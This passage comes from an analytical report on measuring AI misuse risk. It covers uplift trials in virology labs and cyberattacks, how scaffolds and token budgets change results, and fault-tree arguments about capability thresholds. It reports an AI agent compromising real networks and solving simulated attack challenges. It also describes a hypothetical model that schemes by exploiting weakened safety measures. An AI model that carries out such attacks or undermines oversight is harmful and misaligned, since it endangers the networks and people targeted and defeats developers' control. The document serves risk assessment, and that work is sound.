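AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the published paper the task was based on. If they are right, the paper substituted for the model, providing help that the model provided elsewhere. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

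Results differ for hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest randomized trial of AI help in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

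In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help could plausibly have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

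Manual skill seems to have held the novices back at least as much as lack of knowledge. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Lack of knowledge was a problem too, since the models often recommended the wrong materials in the gene-cloning task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise says that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

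The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found more evidence that AI helps novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who used only the internet. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. However, it gives no figures for these laboratory results, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

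None of these laboratory studies included experts, who already have the manual skill that the novices lacked. One of the trial's researchers makes this point in a post for METR (2026). The trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. A trial of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

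Evidence about experts therefore comes mostly from written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI compared 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Experts with access scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some training might gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and better judge the answers. In these cases AI help complements skill rather than replacing it.

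Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 model Mythos 5 also depends on the actor and the weapon. The company treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons, but judges that it does not cross the threshold for novel ones. It says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic uses separate thresholds because the two threats call for different kinds of help.

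There is some evidence that novices gain the most from AI in computer security. AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest of three simulated attacks by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The novices' gains were largest at the start of an attack, and AI seems to have helped them learn the basics and persist more than it helped them finish.

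Two articles disagree about who gained most from AI in a hacking competition where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams, whereas SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained most. The competition can't settle the question because the organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the teams that used it may have already differed from the others.

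### Tools and scaffolding

A model's results also depend on its scaffold, the software around it that supplies instructions, gives it tools and breaks a task into steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed about 13 per cent as much computing power as an unoptimised one to reach a 25 per cent success rate.

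A comparison of software engineering agents bears more directly on substitution. AISI compared the strongest models in a simple scaffold with outside developers' best agents on the benchmark SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. AISI reports that the newest and strongest model in a simple scaffold has historically failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. A good scaffold thus made up for a generation of model improvement, which is what Aizawa calls a compensatory difference. A test that ran each model only in a simple scaffold would have ranked the older model as less capable, although the best agent built on it outperformed the newer model in that scaffold.

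This result is limited because SWE-bench measures how well models repair software, not how well they attack it, and because the gap has recently narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show the difference.

The largest change in the cyber evidence came when RAND replaced chatbots with agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used simple prompts with no real knowledge of hacking in them, and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people worked with 2025 chatbots for up to eight hours and almost never completed the harder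 challenges.

The easiest attack is the clearest case of two routes to one result. Some people completed it themselves with a chatbot's advice, and an agent can now complete it for someone with no expertise. The first route relies on the model's ability to explain and the user's ability to carry out its suggestions, while the second relies on the model's ability to work alone. This difference is relevant by Polger and Shapiro's standard. However, the first route is a minimal pathway only for people who would have failed without the chatbot, and the number of such people is uncertain because the trial's results on uplift were weak.

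RAND's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the agent also ran on newer models than the chatbots did. The simulated targets also had no defenders, so an agent that succeeded against them might fail against a target whose defenders are alert. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

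### Computing budget

Testers measure an agent's computing budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of them. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular raised this limit far above the usual level. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These longer runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so almost any attacker could afford them.

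A larger token budget also lets a model complete longer tasks. AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For frontier models, the same increase in tokens raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14. The same model can therefore fall above or below a threshold, depending on how many tokens the tester allows.

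A defender of thresholds can reply that these tests were just badly run. If capability means what a model can do when properly equipped, the developer should raise the budget until the score stops rising and then apply the threshold to that final score. AISI now tests models at several budgets for this reason. The reply works if the score levels off within a budget the developer can afford, but if the score is still rising when the money runs out, the developer has found only a lower bound on the model's capability.

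The design of a high-budget test can also make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens, let models submit up to 999 answers per run. An attacker who gets only one chance, or can't tell whether an attempt has worked, won't have this advantage. AISI likewise finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can when running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

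A larger computing budget is also an imperfect substitute for a better model. A weak model with a large budget may match a stronger one with a small budget on some tasks. But newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, and on AISI's cyber tasks the gap between them widens as the budget grows. This matters for rule-out inference because attackers can't always make up for a weak model by using more compute.

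### Different models and combinations of models

Models from several developers can now complete the same long attack in a simulation. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In one round of AISI's testing, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help is no longer limited to a few closed models.

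These results show that the harm doesn't depend on one company's model, which matters to anyone trying to prevent it by controlling access. They give less support to the many-pathways objection, because both models may have used the same abilities, in which case one test could detect the danger in both. A defensive exercise in which AISI used several leading models to look for security weaknesses gives a little more evidence that the abilities can differ. The models had different strengths, but each found problems worth fixing. AISI does not say the problems were equally serious, so this isn't a clear case of different abilities producing the same result.

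In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that testing models one at a time does not show the limit of what someone can do with several together. RAND saw an unplanned example when an agent saved time and money by continuing from the progress a different model had made against a target. In both cases, a single model's score leaves out part of what the attacker has available.

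### Attacks in the real world

Real attacks could show whether people with different levels of skill reach similar results with different mixes of human and AI work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports, based on security analyses by AI companies, that malicious actors and state-associated groups are using AI in cyber operations. In one attack in September 2025, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude compromised several networks at once. It ran openly available security-testing tools almost independently and succeeded despite errors in its reasoning and methods.

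This shows that more than one kind of actor uses AI in real attacks, but not that a less skilled group achieved with more AI help what a skilled group achieved with less. To show that, investigators would need to compare attacks of similar severity and know what each group could have done without AI. Developers are poorly placed to supply this information because they see only the misuse they detect on their own services and rarely the rest of an operation. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and security teams build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would make such comparisons easier.

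### Where the pathways converge

Some of the same studies suggest that different pathways have a good deal in common. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups got stuck at the same hard laboratory tasks, so those tasks look like bottlenecks for a novice working alone, with or without AI. An expert or a hired technician might get past them, but no participant had access to either.

AISI also found that, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more computing an agent needed to complete it. This held even for the successful run by any model that used the least computing. No model finished the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. This suggests that agents have no easy shortcut through long tasks, so a test of sustained work might cover many of the attacks they could carry out alone, but it would not cover attacks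 in which people do most of the work.

Capability scores may be correlated even when the pathways to harm differ. The METR post notes that many benchmark scores appear to be highly correlated across different domains, and its author therefore considers the laboratory trial informative about many threat models. If models that are good at one dangerous task are usually good at the others, a single score could be a useful warning about several pathways. This would support a statistical tendency, but not a fixed rule that a low score rules out harm.

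Forecasts related to the laboratory trial are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In that case, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. They may have thought that novices would still face other obstacles, which would be evidence of shared bottlenecks, or that most of the risk comes from people who aren't novices, which would be evidence of separate pathways.

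### Observed, tested and imagined pathways

The evidence for a pathway can be a real event, a test, or only reasoning about what might happen. The grades below apply to whole pathways, so success at one step does not count as a test of the pathway.

| Pathway | Result so far | Grade | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers direct an AI agent against real networks | Several networks compromised | Observed | What the attackers could have done without AI |
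| A novice follows a chatbot's advice in a cyber attack | Some success at the easiest simulated attack | Tested | Whether the chatbot made the difference |
| A novice sets an AI agent to carry out a cyber attack | Success at every challenge in RAND's set | Tested | Whether it works against active defenders |
| A novice uses AI to produce a dangerous virus | Progress at some harmless laboratory tasks | Imagined, with some steps tested | Whether anyone could complete the whole process |
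| An expert team uses AI to design a new biological weapon | Developers' judgements and written tests | Imagined, with some steps tested | How much AI helps experts in a laboratory |
| People hand over authority to AI and can't regain it | Conceptual analysis | Imagined | Whether the loss could become permanent |

The tests support premise 1 fairly well for cyber attacks, at least where the target is passive and the attack is of moderate difficulty. They support it only for single steps in the case of biological weapons. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one process, so the trial doesn't show that novices can complete even one whole pathway.

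Premise 2, that no single measured capability is part of every pathway, has weaker support in both fields. RAND's two routes rely on different abilities, but both may also need the model to recognise common weaknesses in software, which a benchmark could measure. To test the premise, researchers would have to check whether a model that scores badly on that benchmark could still bring about the same result with better tools or more skilled users. AISI's comparison of scaffolds comes closest to this test, but it concerns ordinary programming.

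The imagined pathways are the most numerous and often the most severe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe several, including one in which institutions gradually grow dependent on AI until people can't realistically take back control. They assign no probabilities to these pathways and caution that evidence for one step does not by itself support the rest. Such a pathway is a reason to look for a suitable test, but it can't refute a rule-out claim without some estimate of its likelihood.

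## What several pathways do to a single-capability threshold

The evidence so far doesn't show which capabilities, if any, all the pathways to a severe harm share. We can still deduce what follows if they share any and what follows if they don't, and simple arithmetic shows how large the effect on a threshold could be.

Safety engineers deal with the same problem in machines. They draw fault trees, diagrams that show how failures of parts combine to make a system fail. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced them in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) defines a cut set as a set of parts whose combined failure makes the system fail. A harm pathway is a cut set with the harm in place of the system failure, and a minimal pathway is a minimal cut set.

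### When one capability settles the question

Let each condition be either present or absent, and let *H* be true exactly when the conditions present are enough to cause the harm. Assume that adding a condition never prevents the harm. Two results follow, one for each direction of inference.

The absence of a capability *A* rules out the harm if and only if *A* belongs to every minimal pathway. To prove the "if" part, suppose that *A* belongs to every minimal pathway but the harm occurs without *A*. The conditions present then form a pathway. Removing conditions one at a time, as long as those left are still enough for the harm, eventually leaves a minimal pathway that doesn't contain *A*, which contradicts the assumption. To prove the "only if" part, suppose that some minimal pathway doesn't contain *A*. When only the conditions in that pathway are present, the harm occurs without *A*.

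The rule-in result is that *A* guarantees the harm in a given setting if and only if *A*, together with whatever the setting always supplies, is a pathway by itself. If it is, no further condition can prevent the harm. Otherwise, the harm won't occur when nothing else is present.

Epidemiologists use the same logic when they draw the causes of a disease as slices of a pie. Each complete pie is sufficient to cause the disease. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis, where the bacterium is a slice of every pie, but always alongside other slices. A perfect test for the bacterium can therefore rule the disease out but can't confirm it.

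Both results assume that extra conditions never prevent the harm, but this assumption has exceptions. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a plant that can explode if a safety valve fails while a pump is working, but never if the pump has failed. An AI developer can often deal with such cases by listing "no working safeguard" as one of the conditions for harm. This won't help if the same capability serves both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software may help a criminal exploit them or a company repair them, so a less capable model could leave people at greater risk.

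The "only if" part of the rule-out result also assumes the conditions can occur in any combination. Suppose every model able to plan an attack also has the specialist knowledge for it. A model without the knowledge then can't plan either, so a low knowledge score could rule out a harm that needs planning, even if the knowledge comes from elsewhere in some pathways.

### Four pathways and three roles

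Consider an invented harm that has three requirements. The model must plan the attempt (*P*). The attempt needs specialist knowledge, which can come from the model (*K*) or a human expert (*E*). It also needs code, which the model can write (*C*) or the attacker can obtain as a ready-made tool (*T*). In symbols:

*H* = *P* and (*K* or *E*) and (*C* or *T*)

There are four minimal pathways:

- *P*, *K* and *C*
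- *P*, *K* and *T*
- *P*, *E* and *C*
- *P*, *E* and *T*

All four pathways require planning (*P*), so a model that can't plan can't contribute to this harm. Only two require specialist knowledge (*K*), so a model without it can still contribute through the others. Even if a test for *K* were perfectly accurate, a low score wouldn't show that the model can't contribute to the harm.

An incident that *K* helped cause wouldn't change this. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how minimal cut sets give rise to the actual causes of a failure. If an attack succeeds through *P*, *K* and *C*, the model's knowledge is one of the causes, but the next attacker might rely on an expert instead.

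The four pathways are the different ways to fill three roles: planning, knowledge and code. Leaving any one role empty prevents the harm, which means removing *P*, or both *K* and *E*, or both *C* and *T*. Fault-tree analysts call these groups minimal path sets, the smallest sets of parts that can keep a system running as long as they all work. A developer can test whether its model supplies *K* or *C*, but it can't learn from testing the model whether attackers have experts or ready-made tools. Planning is therefore the only role the developer can show to be empty by testing the model alone.

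Now suppose that in any one attempt the conditions are present with these chances, each independent of the others:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| *P*, planning by the model | 0.5 |
| *K*, knowledge from the model | 0.1 |
| *E*, knowledge from an expert | 0.2 |
| *C*, code from the model | 0.4 |
| *T*, a ready-made tool | 0.5 |

The attempt lacks the knowledge it needs only if both sources fail, so the chance of having it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. The chance of having the code is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. The risk per attempt is therefore

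0.5 × 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.098

or about one success in ten attempts. If the model had no specialist knowledge at all, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.07. More than 70 per cent of the original risk would remain in a model with the lowest possible score for *K*.

### The same capability with different users

To see how the risk depends on the users, let *k* be the chance that the model supplies the knowledge and *e* the chance that an expert does. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *e* + *k*(1 − *e*). Planning and code together contribute a factor of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so

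risk = 0.35(*e* + *k*(1 − *e*))

The last column of the table below gives the slope on *k*, which is how fast the risk rises as the model's knowledge improves.

| Chance of an expert, *e* | Risk when *k* = 0 | Risk when *k* = 0.1 | Slope on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no experts) | 0 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 (mixed) | 0.07 | 0.098 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.1925 | 0.175 |
| 1 (only experts) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

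When *k* is 0.1, the risk is ten times higher if every attempt involves an expert than if none does. A fixed mapping gives only one risk for that value of *k*, which would be wrong for most groups of users.

The slope is 0.35(1 − *e*), which falls to zero as *e* rises to 1, because the model's knowledge makes a difference only when there is no expert. Reliability engineers call this slope Birnbaum's measure. Rausand's *Component Importance* explains that it equals the chance that the rest of the system is in a state where that part decides the outcome. In the mixed case, the model's knowledge decides the outcome when planning succeeds, code is available and there is no expert, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Rausand notes that the measure depends on the other parts and the structure of the system, not on the part's own reliability, so no test of the model's knowledge, however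 good, can show how much that knowledge adds to the risk.

The same thing happens in medicine. Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023), in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, simulate a population in which low education leads to dementia only in combination with another factor, which 6 per cent of people have. Ten per cent of people get dementia whatever their education. Low education therefore raises the rate of dementia by 0.06 × 0.9, or 5.4 percentage points. If half the population would get dementia anyway, the increase would be only 3 points, although low education would work in the same way in each person.

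A regulator would find it hard to set a cut-off for *k*, because the right value depends on what share of attempts have an expert. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 0.05 per attempt. If there are no experts, *k* can be as high as 0.14. If one attempt in ten has an expert, the limit on *k* drops to just under 0.05. If more than about one attempt in seven has an expert, no cut-off is low enough, because the risk is above 0.05 even when *k* is zero.

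Fixing the setting can also turn a capability into a bottleneck. If a developer could keep all experts away from the model, only the two pathways through *K* would remain, so the harm could not occur without *K*. If every user is an expert, *K* belongs to no minimal pathway, and testing for it does not help predict the harm.

### Why results for a mixed group may not carry over

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) uses jade to explain why evidence about one kind of case may not apply to another. Jade is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once took it for one. Kim considers the generalisation that jade is green, which millions of green samples seem to confirm. If every one of those samples turned out to be jadeite, they would strongly confirm that jadeite is green but would be no evidence about nephrite.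 Kim concludes that "jade is green" is two laws joined together and that it lacks projectibility, which means that the cases observed so far don't support a conclusion about the next one.

Kim also shows that if such generalisations were projectible, evidence about one kind of thing could confirm claims about any other kind. Observing many *F*s that are *G* can confirm that all *F*s are *G*. But every *F* is also "*F* or *H*", whatever *H* may be. If the same observations confirmed that everything that is *F* or *H* is *G*, they would also confirm that all *H*s are *G*, even if nobody had observed an *H*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this reasoning, observing men who don't become pregnant would confirm that women don't either.

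Attempts to cause harm with a model's help can be a mixed kind like jade. Suppose evaluators study only novices working without experts, and repeatedly find that 3.5 per cent of attempts succeed with a model at *k* = 0.1. This result is good evidence about the next novice but no evidence about an attempt that includes an expert, where the success rate in the example is 35 per cent. The laboratory trials of AI help with biology have this limitation because none included experts.

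A critic could object that any kind can be split in two. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet we can still learn something about the others by studying African emeralds. Kim replies that emeralds are alike in the relevant respects wherever they come from, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. As the Internet Encyclopedia notes, the argument then depends on a judgement about which things are relevantly alike. For the invented harm, we can use the formula to make that judgement. Results for novices in one city apply to novices in another if *e* and the other chances are the same, but they don't apply to experts.

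Kim's point about laws doesn't rule out predicting from averages. If a fifth of attempts involve experts, the average risk is (0.8 × 0.035) + (0.2 × 0.35) = 0.098, the same figure as before. An evaluator who studied a representative sample could find this average without knowing which attempts involved experts, and use it to predict the average risk of later attempts as long as the proportion of experts stayed the same. If that proportion grew, the prediction would be too low.

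Kim drew a more radical conclusion, aimed at Fodor. If the physical states that realize pain are too varied to appear in a law, he argued, then so is pain itself, because it occurs exactly when one of them does. Psychology would split into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians. Within each group, however, one physical state could be both necessary and sufficient for pain, which makes his local reductions possible. A mapping for a single threat model can work the same way. In the example without experts, risk = 0.35*k*, so each value of *k* corresponds to exactly one level of risk as long as the chances of planning and code don't change.

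Other philosophers dispute Kim's conclusion. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects his claim that multiply realizable kinds are unfit for science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Ned Block and others argue that the different realizers of pain must have some effects in common, or they wouldn't all count as pain. *K* and *E* also have an effect in common, since both supply the knowledge that an attempt needs. The generalisation that the harm occurs when all three roles are filled therefore holds for novices and experts alike. It doesn't make a benchmark of the model's knowledge more useful, because the benchmark measures only one of the two things that can fill the knowledge role.

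### Why the pathways can't be treated as independent

An assessor might work out the chance of each pathway separately and then combine them. The four chances are 0.02 for *P*, *K* and *C*, 0.025 for *P*, *K* and *T*, 0.04 for *P*, *E* and *C*, and 0.05 for *P*, *E* and *T*. If the pathways were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (0.98 × 0.975 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.129

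The correct figure is 0.098, so this is too high by almost a third. The error comes from treating each pathway as having its own separate chance of successful planning, when all four depend on the same plan and fail if it fails. They also share their sources of knowledge and code.

Adding the four chances gives 0.135, which is worse. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that adding is reasonably accurate when failures are rare, but the error grows as they become more common. For ten independent cut sets with a chance of 0.1 each, adding gives 1, or certain failure, when the true chance is 0.65. An exact method has to avoid counting the same event twice, as working with the three roles does in this example.

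Shared conditions can also make an estimate too low. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case, in which a failure requires two events that are really the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The probability of failure is then 0.1, but multiplying as if the events were independent gives 0.01. A developer would make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that rely on the same filter.

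The number of pathways is a poor guide to the risk for similar reasons. Suppose attackers get a second ready-made tool, independent of the first and just as likely to be available. The number of minimal pathways rises by half, from four to six, but the risk rises by only about a fifth, to 0.119. Every pathway still requires planning (*P*), so the harm still can't occur without it.

The five conditions in the calculation by roles may not be independent either. If experts are more likely than novices to have good tools, knowledge and code will tend to occur together, and the risk will be higher than 0.098.

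### The effect of an omitted pathway

So far, a developer could safely rule out the harm by showing that the model can't plan. Now suppose that the list of pathways left one out. An experienced organiser can plan the whole operation and needs the model only for some routine work. Let the chance that this pathway succeeds be 0.02 per attempt, independent of everything else. The total risk becomes

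1 − (0.902 × 0.98) = 0.116

If the model can't plan, only the new pathway remains open, and the risk is 0.02. *P* is no longer part of every minimal pathway, so its absence no longer rules out the harm.

Planning is still the most useful capability to test, since a model without it poses less than a fifth of the risk. A rule-out claim based on planning would still hold if the regulator accepted a risk of 0.05 per attempt, but not if the limit were 0.01. The number of attempts also matters, because deployment risk covers a whole period of use. With 50 attempts a year, a risk of 0.02 per attempt means one success a year on average.

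Omitting a pathway can only make the risk estimate too low, and the developer's test results won't reveal the error. For example, if a model can't plan but the omitted pathway doesn't require planning, every planning test will be accurate and the estimate will still be wrong. A developer can find the omission only by looking for other ways to cause the harm.

For AI, it is hard to list every pathway to a dangerous outcome. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. This works for a nuclear reactor with well-understood parts, but much less well for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended environments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that it favoured historically common scenarios. It defends this choice for forecasts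 of the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk, but accepts that it probably underestimates the total risk if rare events can be extremely severe.

Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers, shows how much can depend on which pathways are listed. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument assumes that severe harm requires both situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth. The external reviewers tested this assumption by drawing up their own list of pathways. In one of them, staff rely too heavily on AI and let the company's safety measures weaken, and a later model exploits the weaknesses. The current model's part in this pathway doesn't seem to require stealth, so showing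 that the model lacks stealth would not rule out that part.

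## First reply: a separate mapping for each threat model

If the same score means different things for novices and experts, a developer can use a separate mapping for each group. Philosophers of mind replied to Putnam in the same way soon after he published his argument.

### Identities that hold within a domain

David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969, in a review of the book that first published Putnam's paper. He argued that an identity claim is always relative to a domain, even if the domain isn't stated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis illustrated the dispute with three statements about a lottery: there is only one winning number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. The statements seem to contradict one another, but all three are true if there is one winning number per week, this week's is 03 and last week's was 61. Similarly, pain can have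 just one physical realization per type of nervous system and still be c-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs.

Later reductionists supported him with examples from science, most often temperature. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy, because the molecules can only vibrate within a lattice. It is defined differently again in a plasma, whose molecules have broken apart, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules. Putnam's own example of a successful identity, that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, therefore holds only for gases. Yet temperature remains a textbook case of reduction, with a separate reduction for each state of matter.

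Kim gave the idea a general form. His "structure-specific" bridge laws say that if something has a structure of type *S*, it is in mental state *M* if and only if it is in physical state *P*:

*Sx* → (*Mx* ⇄ *Px*)

Creatures with a different structure have their own law, with the same *M* but a different *P*. Kim agreed with Putnam and Fodor that multiple realizability rules out a single reduction for all creatures, and he expected the relevant structures to be narrower than biological species. But he held that local reductions are normal in science and enough for any reasonable purpose.

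The AI version puts a threat model *T* in the place of the structure. The threat model fixes the actor, the target and the method, and it has its own cut-off, *c*(*T*):

*T* → (*R* > *r* ⇄ *s* ≥ *c*(*T*))

The invented harm in the previous section behaves this way. When no attempt involves an expert, a regulator can turn any acceptable risk into a limit on the model's knowledge, *k*. When every attempt does, the mapping is still definite but flat, so no cut-off on *k* would change the risk.

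### From a benchmark score to annual damage

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to build such mappings. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyber attacks.

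Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For attackers, the team used RAND's five levels of operation, from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). It took the targets from official lists of critical infrastructure and the types of attack from a study of real incidents. The team then narrowed the 560 possible scenarios to nine. It favoured combinations with a historical record and dropped near-duplicates, scenarios in which it expected AI to make no real difference, and unrealistic scenarios, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets.

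**Breaking a scenario into factors.** The risk of a scenario is the product of four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. It included only the tactics that a scenario needs and assumed that the attack fails if any of them fails. The chance of success is therefore the chance that the first tactic succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on.

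A tactic is a role that many techniques can fill, much as a model or an expert could fill the knowledge role in the invented harm. Most of the multiple realization is therefore inside the steps. The team sometimes splits a tactic into techniques, but it usually asks experts for one estimate that covers them all. It decided against attack trees, which would lay out the separate routes through a typical network, because no single network is typical enough, data about particular networks are scarce, and experts would have had too many branches to estimate.

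The team next estimates the baseline, which is the damage attackers would do without useful AI, from historical rates, case studies and expert review. To test whether expert review catches mistakes, the team replaced three of the twelve probabilities it sent one reviewer with false ones, and he objected to all three.

**Choosing benchmarks.** Each factor that AI might change needs a benchmark. The team wanted benchmarks that researchers respect, that current models had not yet mastered, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. It considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each factor depends on only one benchmark.

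**Asking experts.** For each factor, experts suppose a certain benchmark task is the hardest a model can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate the factor's value if attackers have full access to that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and analysts can fill in the values between them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer again.

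The last step combines the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The aim is to support statements such as "if a model scores above this mark, we can be 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

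### Results for nine kinds of cyber attack

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. It asked each participant for 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five capability levels. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

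The table shows how the estimated risk changed from the baseline when attackers had the best models of October 2025. The top scores then were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench.

| Attacker | Attack | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | Up (largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Up |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Up |
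| OC3 | Overloading a service until it fails | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage | Down |

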